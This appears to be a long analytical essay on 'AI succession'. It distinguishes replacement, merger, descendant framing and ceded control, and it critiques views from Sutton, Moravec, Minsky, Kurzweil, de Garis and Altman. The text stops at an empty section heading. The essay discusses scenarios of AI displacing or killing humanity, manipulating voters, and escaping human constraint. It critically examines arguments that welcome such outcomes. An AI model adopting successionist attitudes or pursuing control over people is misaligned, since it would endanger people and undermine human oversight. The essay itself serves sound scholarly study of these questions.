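# What AI Scientists Claim When They Welcome Succession by AI

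## Four things "AI succession" can mean

AI succession means that humanity's leading place in the world passes to AI systems, whatever then happens to humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec was already writing about intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in the 1980s. The idea has drawn more attention as companies have set out to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly every mental task. Many researchers see succession as a danger. Others, including some well-known AI scientists, think it would be good or at least acceptable, a view called successionism. People who argue about succession often have different futures in mind. The word can mean that AIs exist instead of humans, that humans become partly artificial, that AIs count as humanity's children, or that humans live on without being in charge.

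Richard Sutton, one of those scientists, works at the University of Alberta and helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk for a mathematics institute at UCLA, he wrote that one can see AI as the "inevitable next big step" in how the universe develops. If so, he wrote, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

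Neither remark makes clear what would happen to people. Some steps in evolution ended with a new species displacing an older one, and Sutton may mean a step of that kind. Perhaps humans take the step themselves, by adding machines to their bodies and minds. The mention of pride would make the AIs offspring, since parents feel pride in their children. An adventure is something one lives through, so he may picture people alive and well in a world that AIs run. The rest of the abstract leans a little towards coexistence, since Sutton also argues there that the politics of AI is like the politics of people and that both call for "decentralized cooperation", which requires at least two living parties. Still, people and AIs could cooperate for a century and then reach any of the four outcomes.

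### The four claims

The replacement claim is that humans will die out or be removed, and AIs will exist instead of them. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper proposing an ethics for a society of humans and AIs, describes, as a warning, a world that gives up human civilisation for a hundred trillion barely happy AIs in datacentres. The paper says replacement could also happen without a war, if people stand by while economic forces wear down their influence.

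"Replacement" has a milder and probably more common sense, the automation of jobs. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into a dominance doctrine (whoever builds advanced AI first overpowers everyone else), an extinction doctrine and a replacement doctrine. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most of the tasks that people now perform, but civilisation carries on and humans keep a part in the economy, even if only as consumers and owners of capital. The extinction doctrine covers both the death of the species and scenarios in which people gradually hand over control. So an expert who predicts that AI will "replace humans" may be talking about jobs. The two senses overlap in *Eigenism*, which treats a rush to automate the world with billions of interchangeable AI agents as itself a form of replacement.

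The merger claim is that humans will join with machines and become the successors themselves. They could do this through implants, other kinds of enhancement, or uploading, which means copying or transferring a person's mind to a computer. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that succession will go to digital intelligence or to "augmented humans", people whose abilities technology has extended. The phrase could cover anything from a biological person with very good tools to a mind with no body, and Sutton did not say how much augmentation he had in mind.

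The descendant framing is the claim that AIs are humanity's children, so their future counts as ours. Sutton told Patel that people could call AIs "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements, or call them "not us" and feel horrified, and that this seemed to him like a choice. If it is a choice, someone who makes it has said how they intend to regard AIs, but not how AIs will behave.

Ceded control means that humans go on living beside AIs but no longer decide how the world is run. For example, AIs might manage the governments, banks and armies while people lead comfortable private lives. Real statements tend to be vaguer. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a report on an event in Toronto, Sutton suggested that in some contexts it might be fitting to see AI more as citizens than as tools, though he did not want that kind of autonomy for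 every system and named self-driving vehicles as an exception. Citizenship for AIs would not amount to ceded control as long as humans held most of the votes and wealth, but it would if AIs came to outnumber and out-earn them.

### Four questions that separate them

The simplest question about any of these futures is whether biological humans still exist, but the answer should specify when and how many. A speaker who promises that people will be fine for the next fifty years has not ruled out replacement after that. A few thousand survivors in a reserve would keep the species going, but most people want more than that from survival.

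It is harder to say who makes the decisions, because control comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that any statement about control must specify who has it and at what level. By that definition, a person may decide everything about their own household while humanity as a whole decides nothing about its future. Sutton makes a similar distinction when he tells Patel that people have much more control over their own lives and families than over the far future. He also calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. "Humans no longer decide" and "AIs decide" are therefore separate claims, and a speaker may believe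 only one of them.

Answers vary most on what makes a successor "ours." The criterion might be that it was once a human person, that humans built it, that it shares human values, that it has the same moral worth as a human being, or merely that it started out on Earth. Some of these are much stricter than others. The last would include both an uploaded human and any machine built in a Texas factory.

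AI succession could happen with or without the agreement of the people affected. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2025), describes a case of each. In one, a superintelligence uses honest philosophical arguments to convince everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. In the other, it attacks with drones and engineered pathogens while wrecking the systems that keep people fed. Torres separates the process of Going Extinct from the condition of Being Extinct. Agreement affects the process, and how much that matters morally depends on one's ethics. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths on the way there, so a species that freely chose to stop having children would have done nothing bad. On further-loss views, the absence of everyone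 who would have lived later is itself a loss, and consent cannot make up for it. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy.

Agreement among the engineers at an AI company does not bind anyone else. A superintelligence skilled at persuasion might also win people over by means that nobody would count as consent, which is presumably why Torres requires that the arguments be good and the choice free of coercion.

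These are the answers each claim implies. "Open" means a speaker can make the claim and believe either answer.

| Claim | Do biological humans still exist? | Who makes the decisions? | What makes the successor "ours"? | Did the people affected agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | No | AIs | Nothing has to | Open: anything from massacre to voluntary childlessness |
| Merger | Open: yes with implants, no if everyone uploads | Augmented or uploaded humans | The successors used to be human themselves | Open: joining may be a free choice, while people who decline may have none |
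| Descendant framing | Open | Open, though usually the "children" | Humans made them | Open |
| Ceded control | Yes | AIs, or nobody in particular | Nothing has to | Open: a vote, a slow drift or a seizure of power |

Two things stand out. The descendant framing settles only the matter of kinship. A person who calls AIs our children has not said whether the parents are still alive, so the claim can sit on top of replacement as easily as on top of coexistence. And the column on agreement is open all the way down. None of the four claims carries consent with it, which means that a listener has to ask about it every time. (Critics go further and dispute whether merger, descent and ceded control lead anywhere other than replacement in the end.)

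Sutton's abstract leaves every cell of the table empty. He says more in the interview with Patel, where he expects the most intelligent things around to gain resources and power, calls kinship with AIs a matter of choice, and says that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He does not say there whether biological humans will go on existing. His wish for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable. If succession will come whatever anyone wants, people can agree to its manner and perhaps its pace, but they cannot really refuse it. The most charitable reading is that Sutton wants no one forced into augmentation or out of their home along the way, which would be a real constraint even on an inevitable process.

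### Predicting, accepting, welcoming, calling it a duty

A speaker can take at least four attitudes to any of these claims. To predict replacement is to say that it will happen. To accept it is to say that one could live with it, or at least would not fight it. To welcome it is to say that it would be good. The strongest attitude is to call it a duty, which implies that people who try to prevent it are doing wrong.

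Different evidence bears on each meaning. A prediction depends on facts about technology, economics and politics, and a person can make it in despair. Many researchers who think AI is likely to displace humanity spend their careers trying to prevent it, and nobody should call them successionists. Acceptance and welcome rest on values. A duty needs a moral principle strong enough to override what the people affected want, and few principles are that strong. *Eigenism* considers one that might be, the utilitarian principle that we should produce the greatest total happiness. Enough barely happy AIs would have more total happiness than humans ever could, so the principle "seems to demand" replacing humans with them. This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. *Eigenism* rejects the replacement by giving the most moral weight to individuals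 who bring something irreplaceable to their community, which a mass of near-identical AIs would not do. Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, argues instead that humanity ought to build a "worthy successor", an AI valuable enough that humans should want it to take over.

Speakers often slide from one attitude to the next without marking the change. Sutton's abstract joins "inevitable" to "embraced" with "in which case". But people may reasonably dread something inevitable, such as old age, so Sutton needs a further reason to welcome succession. He gives Patel two. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so success would be a triumph. The second is that the move from beings that reproduce to beings that somebody designs is a great stage in the history of the universe. His "should" also seems to concern how people ought to feel about succession,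 and he does not go as far as saying that they ought to bring it about.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher and a critic of these attitudes, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and that ideologies will spread which relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Calling replacement inevitable is a prediction, calling it desirable corresponds to welcoming it, and calling it heroic comes close to treating it as a duty. If Kulveit is right, his account explains why such views might catch on, but it doesn't show whether any of them is true.

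### Where "successionism" came from

In a 2026 essay against the idea, the writer Rudolf Laine credits the word to Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. Critch used it in a blog post that was online by October 2024, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He introduced it "for lack of a better term", which suggests he was coining it, though someone may have used it earlier.

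Critch used "successionist" more narrowly than people do now. His successionist expects AI to cause human extinction within the lifetime of people now living, and accepts it. In the terms above, that is replacement plus acceptance, and enthusiasm isn't required. He listed several attitudes that can lead a person to this view, including selfishness, short-sightedness and hatred of humanity. Two others resemble the gentler claims. One is a willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, in which technology takes us beyond human limits, and the other is the habit of thinking of AIs as humanity's children. Critch said explicitly that seeing AIs as children need not lead to accepting extinction, though he had met people for whom it did. He therefore treated kinship as a possible cause of successionism, though a later reader might take it for a form of successionism.

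### How earlier distinctions fit

Laine uses the word more broadly and distinguishes two kinds. Control successionism is the belief that something other than human judgement should direct the world's future. It ranges from a mild version, in which AIs that cannot take bribes make new forms of government possible, to the view that humans are the wrong beings to make choices, even about their own lives. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs that have experiences, could be good, and could be better than a human future.

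Control successionism is ceded control with approval added. Experiential successionism corresponds more loosely to replacement, because it is a view about what would have value, and a person could hold it while hoping that humans survive forever. Laine has no separate category for merger or descent. Neither category covers someone who only predicts succession, since both are views about what would be good or right. The distinction helps identify whether a successionist thinks humans are dispensable for running things or for being the ones for whom things go well or badly.

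Writing in Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes at least six ways humanity could go extinct. Terminal extinction happens if our species dies out for good, and final extinction happens if it dies out and leaves no successors. Replacement is therefore terminal extinction without final extinction. Merger by uploading could also cause terminal extinction, when the last biological human moved into a computer. If an upload is the same person, that might happen without anyone dying in the ordinary sense. Ceded control involves neither kind of extinction, so Torres's terms don't cover who is in charge.

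Someone who worries only about final extinction may see nothing to fear in replacement, and a definition of existential risk can build in that attitude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and in *Existential Risks* he defined it as a risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not mention Homo sapiens. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, wrote in answers to common questions that "humanity" in this context does not mean the biological species, as quoted in the Alignment Forum entry *Existential risk*. By contrast, the philosophy paper *‘Humanity’* begins from a dictionary definition, the collective of all living human beings, and guesses that a random person would give roughly the same one.

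Suppose "human extinction" means that humanity once existed and no longer does, and "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life. Torres argues that if a superintelligence built on Earth killed every human being, human extinction would not have occurred, because the superintelligence would itself be an example of humanity. Torres says this would still be a horrible catastrophe and compares it to genocide.

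Someone who likes Bostrom's definition could reply in two ways. One is to deny that an AI is a form of life, in which case killing everyone would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life after all (setting aside clever animals). The more important reply is that an AI that wiped out humanity and then covered the galaxy with something worthless would have drastically curtailed what Earth-originating intelligence could become, which Bostrom's definition also counts as an existential catastrophe. Replacing humanity falls outside the definition only if the successor does something worthwhile with the future. Bostrom also never claimed that everything outside the definition is tolerable. In the same paper he writes that a world war or a decade of Nazi-style rule would be extremely horrible even if humanity could recover. But his definition makes the question depend entirely on the quality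 of the successor, and no longer requires that biological people survive.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose wording Torres also examines, use "human" for Homo sapiens and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including descendants that belong to another species or are not biological. An AI would therefore need both the right ancestry and sufficient moral status to count as human, whereas Bostrom's definition considers only origin and intelligence. Torres points out that two people can agree that human extinction must not happen while one of them is working to build the species that would supplant Homo sapiens. Torres adds, though, that many people now worry about a superintelligence that would not count as human even on these broad definitions. If such a machine killed everyone, Bostrom, Greaves, MacAskill and someone using the dictionary definition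 could all call it a catastrophe for humanity.

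## Books and essays from Moravec to Altman

Sutton's abstract may be vague only because it is short. Books and long essays have room to cover whether people survive, who is in charge, what makes the machines ours and whether anybody agreed to succession. Most people who have written about it at length answer some of these questions plainly, though several change an answer a few pages later.

### Moravec's "mind children"

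Moravec was about forty and at Carnegie Mellon University when he published *Mind Children* in 1988. His forecast started from his work on robot vision. Programs that find edges and movement in an image do roughly what the retina does, so the computing power they need is a rough measure of the retina's. *The Age of Robots* (1993), an essay that restates the estimate, puts the retina at a billion computations a second and, by scaling up, the whole brain at ten trillion. Moravec also worked out how much computation a dollar had bought at various dates, starting with clerks doing sums by hand, and extended the curve into the future. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), a Spanish-language account of a recent magazine profile of Moravec, he predicted that machines would match the human brain in 2028. He expected them to then design better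 versions of themselves.

In passages from the book reproduced on the website organism.earth, Moravec promises "not oblivion" but a "postbiological" world, in which cultural change has "swept away" humanity, now "usurped by its own artificial progeny". If humanity has been swept away, it has been replaced. "Usurped" suggests that nobody agreed to this, and "progeny" frames the machines as humanity's descendants.

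Moravec's claim that a race can be swept away without oblivion is odd. He argues that humans carry two inheritances, one in their genes and one in their culture, meaning everything people learn and store in brains, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain and improve themselves, the culture can avoid oblivion by passing from machine to machine, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". Whether that should comfort anyone depends on whether they value the culture or the people who have it. If every Icelander died and a foreign university went on reading the sagas in Icelandic, Icelandic culture would survive in a sense, but few people would say that the Icelanders had escaped oblivion.

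Moravec also describes how humans could merge with machines. He imagines a robot surgeon who replaces a conscious patient's brain bit by bit with a computer simulation, until the mind runs entirely on the machine. He would offer the procedure to dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid, and he ends with a "supercivilization, the synthesis of all solar-system life". In this part of the book human minds do survive into the future, as one part of that synthesis. He adds that any mind hoping for immortality, human or artificial in origin, must keep rebuilding itself from the inside. An uploaded person and a robot that was never a person may therefore end up much alike.

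The poet and novelist Brad Leithauser (1989) reviewed Moravec's book for the New Yorker in *No Loyalty to DNA*. He enjoyed it but raised two objections that still apply. The first is that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that a deathless human might not be human, so "on the day when man makes himself immortal he makes himself extinct". A defender could reply that people already live much longer than their ancestors did and are still human, though Leithauser was worried about abolishing death, not postponing it. The second is that Moravec assumes, without arguing for it, that a mind is a kind of machine. Moravec first puts a robot's "pleasure" and "pain" signals in quotation marks and then drops the quotation marks, as if robots and people felt the same thing. Calling robots our descendants depends on this assumption, because if they feel nothing, they are our children only figuratively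 and nobody would be there to enjoy the inheritance.

In a 1989 article, Moravec calls himself "an author who cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and who suggests how to help bring that about. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critic's essay in Truthdig, quotes the article.

### The retirement passage

His second book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, came out about a decade later and has a kinder tone. His synopsis, published as *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, includes a passage about humanity's retirement, from which Sutton later took a phrase for a lecture. Moravec makes all four claims within a few sentences of that passage, and his attitude changes along the way.

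| What Moravec writes | Which claim it makes | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Robots will "displace humans from essential roles" | Automation of jobs, perhaps the start of ceded control | Prediction |
| "Rather quickly, they could displace us from existence" | Replacement | Prediction of something possible |
| He is "not as alarmed as many", because the machines are "our progeny" | Descendant framing | Acceptance |
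| They are "ourselves in more potent form" | Nearest to merger, although no human has joined with anything | Acceptance |
| They embody "humanity's best hope for a long-term future" | Descendant framing, with machines now included in "humanity" | Welcome |
| We should help them and "bow out when we can no longer contribute" | Replacement | Duty |
| We can probably arrange "a comfortable retirement before we fade away" | Ceded control, followed by replacement | Welcome, then acceptance |
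| "Tame" superintelligences could look after us "for a while" | Coexistence, with people still directing some machines | Hope |
| The future belongs to the "wild" ones | AIs in charge, with or without people | Prediction |

The weakest step in Moravec's argument comes early, when he responds to the prospect of human extinction by claiming that robots are our children. Parents do generally accept that their children will outlive them, but they would have died anyway, and their children don't cause their deaths, whereas robots that displaced humanity would cause its extinction. The comparison also treats the whole species as ageing parents. Many children will presumably be alive when the robots take over, and an ageing parent's reasons for acceptance don't apply to them.

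"Ourselves in more potent form" implies more than kinship, because even a more capable child is a different person from the parent. The phrase would be literally true only if human minds moved into the machines, as they do in the surgery in *Mind Children*, but in this passage people build the machines and fade away.

Moravec says "it behooves us" to "bow out" when we can "no longer contribute". That condition is a test of usefulness, although "bow out" sounds voluntary, and he doesn't say what happens to people who fail the test and want to stay. "It behooves us" mildly expresses a duty, so Moravec is telling people how to behave, whereas Sutton's remarks to Patel were mostly about how people ought to feel.

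On the most charitable reading, humans would fade away slowly and painlessly, though "rather quickly" doesn't sound like a slow fade. People would live well on the labour of tame machines and have fewer children or convert themselves into something else, until no biological humans were left, without anyone having killed anyone. This would be close to Torres's case of voluntary childlessness, and someone who holds an equivalence view about extinction should find little wrong with it. Moravec hopes for a comfortable retirement but does not promise one. He compares the tame machines to children whom their parents have persuaded to look after them, and says that such relationships need advance planning and "diligent maintenance".

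Moravec writes in *Robot* (1999), in a sentence quoted in the publisher's description, that intelligent machines will grow from us, learn our skills and "share our goals and values", and can therefore be seen as children of our minds. This test is stricter than having been built by humans, since a machine that humans built but that shared none of their goals or values would not count as progeny. Moravec does not apply the test to the wild intelligences, which by definition are beyond human constraints and to which, in his account, the future belongs.

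### How the retirement would work

Moravec had already worked out the practical side in his 1993 essay, which is more careful than the synopsis. If robots do all the work, he argues, people have no wages to buy what the robot companies make. He proposes taxing the companies and paying the money out as pensions, through something like American Social Security, while "gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth". He insists on the word "pension" because he is describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". He cites the oil-rich Gulf states and, with more qualification, Switzerland as examples of populations living well on other people's work.

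Humans would keep legal control during this period. Only humans would vote, and Moravec sees little reason for qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because a robot can be built to enjoy it. Voters would require human rights and anti-trust law to be written into the minds of the robot companies, along with "police" clauses that make law-abiding companies act together against any rogue.

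In practice, however, the companies would compete for customers by modelling human psychology in ever greater detail, and they would steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". People would still have the vote, but the machines would shape what they wanted to vote for. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people would then have very little control.

Moravec sets clearer rules for merger here than in his other texts discussed so far. He worries that a person who had turned into a robot and was not bound by corporate law could trample the planet. He therefore proposes that people may improve their biology within broad human limits and stay. Anyone who wants full conversion must give up their legal standing as a human, including police protection, their pension, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get complete freedom and a severance payment large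 enough to set up a homestead in space. Voters might also let them leave behind one copy of themselves, psychologically modified to prefer staying. The proposal deals with consent better than the retirement passage does, because it states both the choice and what people would give up by converting.

The converted people, whom Moravec calls "ex-humans", join companies that have lost contact with Earth. He calls both groups "Exes" and expects their different origins to blur as they trade designs. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and this may be a routine fate for people "who dally too long on slow Earth" before converting. A human in 2100 who relied on the right to convert later could therefore wait too long to survive among the Exes.

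The essay also gives reason to doubt that the successors will share human values. The laws built into the space companies lose their significance as the companies alter themselves "without direction from human voters", and Darwinian selection remains "the final arbiter" of what survives. Moravec replies that superintelligent beings will have reason to be decent, because they will live a very long time and remember every past dealing, so cheats will find no partners. He thinks that ex-humans will stay decent in any case, since nobody would choose to become a psychopath. The argument from reputation is reasonable for beings who need one another's cooperation, but it protects the retired humans least. They would have little to offer except their business as customers, which a company that has left Earth no longer needs.

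In the abstract of the same essay, Moravec writes that, "depending on your point of view", humanity will have produced a "worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new. Faggella now uses "worthy successor" as a term of his own. Moravec thus treats the difference between descent and merger as a matter of perspective, much as Sutton told Patel that calling AIs "our offspring" is a choice. That may be right from far enough away, but for a particular person alive at the time, whether her mind continues in a machine or stops is a matter of fact.

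Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for Wired in 1995 and suggested that the arrangement seemed unstable. According to the extract in Elon University's archive of predictions, Moravec agreed, and said that crafting the machines and the laws controlling them would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Platt summarised the reward as comfort and plenty, "at least for a while". In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec told the artist Dike Blair that he saw "no alternative" to retirement. A 1999 review in The Futurist noted that he had mused that people might end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

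In 2026 New York magazine published a profile of Moravec, now 77 and ill, in which he said that progress was roughly on schedule. But Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, reports that he admitted one important mistake. He had expected people to write advanced AI as modular programs, whereas today's neural networks develop their abilities from data. He concluded that people will be even less able to constrain them and will have to make way in any case. He regards this as a natural passing from one generation to the next and not as an evil, though he grants that it could end in a conflict like that of Oedipus, who killed his father. In his earlier plan, human pensioners would be safe because voters could write laws into the machines' minds. If nobody can do that reliably, the pensioners depend on the machines' goodwill, so Moravec should be less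 confident in the plan, though he seems calm about this.

### People who become the machines

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, borrowed the phrase "mind children" from Moravec for *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), an essay that is mostly about health. He observes that medicine has greatly raised the average life span but not the maximum, which seems to be about 115 years. Because cells make random errors and no repair scheme can catch them all, he proposes replacing body parts as they wear out. He calls hearts "merely clever pumps" and expects no great difficulty in replacing any part except the brain. Swapping your brain for somebody else's would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity".

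Minsky proposes copying the brain instead, reproducing each part just well enough to have the right effects on the others. If a brain has a trillion components, a million machines that each build a thousand parts a second could finish it in about fifteen minutes. He also wants to add to the brain's capacity. The psychologist Thomas Landauer found that people retain at most about two bits of new information a second. Over a century of twelve-hour days, that would come to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky expects researchers to attach accessories through electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain, and eventually to replace every part, which he describes as "making ourselves into machines".

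Up to this point the essay is about merger, in which the successors are the same people with better hardware. Minsky then asks whether machines will replace us, and says that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He prefers to think of future intelligent machines as mind children, as Moravec does. But children are new people. In a later paragraph he moves within two sentences from replacement bodies and brains to designing "mind-children" that think a million times faster than we do. By the end he is asking what these children should know, how many of them to produce and who should decide their attributes. The question of how many to produce would not arise if he were only giving existing people new brains.

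Minsky ends *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* by answering "Yes, but they will be our children." The standfirst in the printed magazine instead answers yes "as we engineer replacement bodies and brains", after which "we" will live longer. The standfirst, which an editor may have written, summarizes the argument better, since most of the argument gives no reason to think anyone but us will inherit the Earth. Minsky's own test of identity also distinguishes us with new bodies and brains from our "children". If my knowledge and processes make me who I am, a designed mind that has none of them is someone else.

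In Minsky's defence, he may have thought the line between "us" and "them" would blur. He imagines a scheme that reviews two people's minds and compiles one new mind from both. Such a mind would be partly a continuation of the two people and partly their offspring, and if there were many of them, "us" and "them" might stop being useful words. People who were never copied would still be left out, and Minsky does not say what happens to them.

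Minsky informally polled several audiences, and at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. He found this "rather worrisome" and wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous because they have little to lose. But his scientist friends could think of centuries' worth of problems to work on. The polls gave him some evidence that most people would decline longer lives. He treated this as a fact about their psychology and did not go on to ask whether a transformation that changes the world for everyone needs their agreement.

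Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, avoids Minsky's jump from self to child by making people part of the change he predicts. His books *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) forecast that machine intelligence will have transformed human life by around 2045. In the later book, he expects that during the 2030s tiny robots in the brain will connect its outer layers to computers in the cloud. People would then think partly with their brains and partly with those computers. The computers would soon do most of the thinking, because they improve and neurons don't.

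Nobody hands over to anyone in Kurzweil's account, so to that extent it is a merger. But he also broadens the meaning of "human". In the 2005 book he argues that most of our civilisation's intelligence will eventually be non-biological, but that the civilisation will still be human because the new intelligence will derive from human design and because ours is the species that goes beyond its limits. To his credit, he says openly that our understanding of the word will move beyond its biological origins.

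The new meaning also covers machines that no human ever merged with, since they too can derive from human design. If that is enough to be human, a future in which every person has merged and a future in which only AIs remain both count as "still human". Kurzweil clearly means the first, and he doesn't expect biological people to be wiped out, but someone could use his definition unchanged to defend the second. Greaves and MacAskill's definition at least requires comparable moral status as well.

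Kurzweil is less clear about agreement. He pictures people adopting the technology step by step, as they did computers and phones, and each step would presumably be voluntary. But if most thinking eventually happens outside the skull, people who refuse the technology will have little say over a world that moves too fast for them to follow.

### Stating the price

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis spent years trying to build artificial brains. His book *The Artilect War* (2005) divides people by what they want to do about "artilects", his word for artificial intellects vastly more capable than humans. Cosmists want to build artilects and regard doing so as humanity's destiny. Terrans want to prevent this because nobody could rule out that the artilects would exterminate humanity. Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

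These camps correspond closely to positions that other writers conflate. Cyborgists want to merge with the machines, while Cosmists want to build separate successors and knowingly accept the risk that these will replace humans. De Garis doesn't soften the Cosmist position by calling the artilects children, and he doesn't guarantee anyone a retirement. He argues that such machines would be too complex for their builders to predict, so the builders could not reduce the risk to zero. A Terran who accepts only zero risk must therefore prevent anyone from building them.

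De Garis expects the disagreement to end in war. He thinks the Terrans would have to strike early, while they could still win, and he estimates billions of dead by extrapolating the death tolls of past wars to the weapons of the later twenty-first century. He still sides with the Cosmists, though he admits that the prospect torments him. His answers to the four questions are unusually complete: humans may well not survive, artilects would hold the power, his case for building them does not rest on kinship, and a great many people would not have agreed to it.

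Readers may find de Garis's position monstrous, and they can certainly doubt his forecast. A trend in deaths from a handful of wars is poor evidence about a war over artilects, and the largest powers have avoided fighting each other directly for a long time. But his position is clear enough that someone who thinks no cosmic achievement could be worth the risk of such a war can dispute it directly, and he cannot reply that he only meant implants.

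### Merger as a way out

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, is a businessman and not a scientist, but few people have more influence over whether succession by AI happens. His 2017 blog post *The Merge* treats merger as an escape from replacement. Altman writes that people can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree, or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He also says that humans will be the first species to "design our own descendants", so replacement, merger and descent all appear within two sentences.

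Earlier in the essay, Altman cites the control people have already ceded as evidence that the merge has begun. He writes that phones "control us and tell us what to do when" and that search engines decide what people think. He says he found it very hard to resist the algorithms himself. These examples do show people losing control over their lives, but they are odd examples of merger, because someone who cannot put down a phone has not become part machine and has no say in what the phone's algorithms are for.

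He argues for merger as a way to avoid conflict. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so it would be better to have "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The aim is humane, but merger may not achieve it. Humans are already one species and regularly fight each other. People with AI in their heads might also be a greater threat to those without it than either group is to the other now. Moravec saw this danger, which is why he wanted to send converted humans off the planet.

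Altman's essay is vague about what a merge would be. It could mean electrodes in the brain, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". Friendship with a chatbot would leave biological humans as they are. It would also leave two rival species, so this mildest version of the merge wouldn't serve Altman's purpose unless the chatbot's friendship were sincere and it had the power to act on it.

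Altman also doesn't consider a future in which humans neither merge with AI nor fade because they decide not to build their rivals. He thinks the process "probably cannot be stopped", since scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them. Yet he ends by calling for worldwide coordination, and he doesn't explain why countries that could coordinate well enough to manage a merge couldn't also slow it down. Perhaps it is easier to agree on how to do something profitable than to agree not to do it, but he doesn't make that argument.

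Critics have read the essay as a forecast of the end of the species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even his good outcome would mean the complete disappearance of humanity. This is too strong, since one form of merge the essay describes is close friendship with a chatbot. It would be fair if the merge meant uploading everyone. The Nation (2026) is more cautious, saying that Altman made clear, "until very recently", that he did not expect humanity to exist in its current form for long.

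Altman has since put money into the idea. In August 2025, before Merge Labs had fully launched, the Financial Times reported that the company, which aims to connect brains to computers, was valued at $850 million, according to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that one approach the company was considering would use gene therapy to modify brain cells and an ultrasound device implanted in the head to detect and influence their activity. Altman was noncommittal when journalists asked him about the venture over dinner, saying "We have not done that deal yet," according to the report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Brain Chip Venture Is Mulling Gene Therapy Approach*. Merge Labs later launched with $252 million from backers including OpenAI and Altman, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam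 Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

The device that Bloomberg described would be a modest form of merger. Its user would still be a living human with a human brain, and could presumably have it removed. The investment shows that Altman takes the idea seriously enough to pay for it, but not whether he still thinks that the alternative is to fade away. It also means that OpenAI is building the technology that Altman thought might leave people behind while owning part of a company that could sell them a way to keep up. That may be a sensible hedge, but it is also a reason to look closely at any claim from OpenAI that merging is the only way to keep up. The implant would give a customer a faster connection to an AI, but whether the AI was on their team would still depend on how OpenAI or another company had trained it.

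## Public lectures by Sutton and Schmidhuber

Moravec, Minsky and Altman set out their views on succession mainly in print, while Sutton has made most of his case in public talks. Since 2023 he has presented it in Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Singapore and the United States. Hosts, students and journalists wrote up most of these talks, so some of the wording and the choice of what to report are theirs.

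Sutton was thinking about succession well before 2023. *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, by the Korean blogger fishpoint, reposts Sutton's list of his talks, which includes a 2013 class on the AI singularity and "digital immortality". According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he asked an audience in 2015 to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He evidently counted the killing as a failure. But he was then asking about something else, because someone can agree that humans need not be the last intelligent species and still think it terrible for a machine to kill them all.

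Sutton sounded much gentler in a 2022 talk. According to *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), a notice from Amii, the Alberta institute where he is chief scientific adviser, he argued that people should aim to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". The words "or become" make a large difference, because people who merged with AI would still be the same people, while beings they created might replace them.

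### Three talks in 2023

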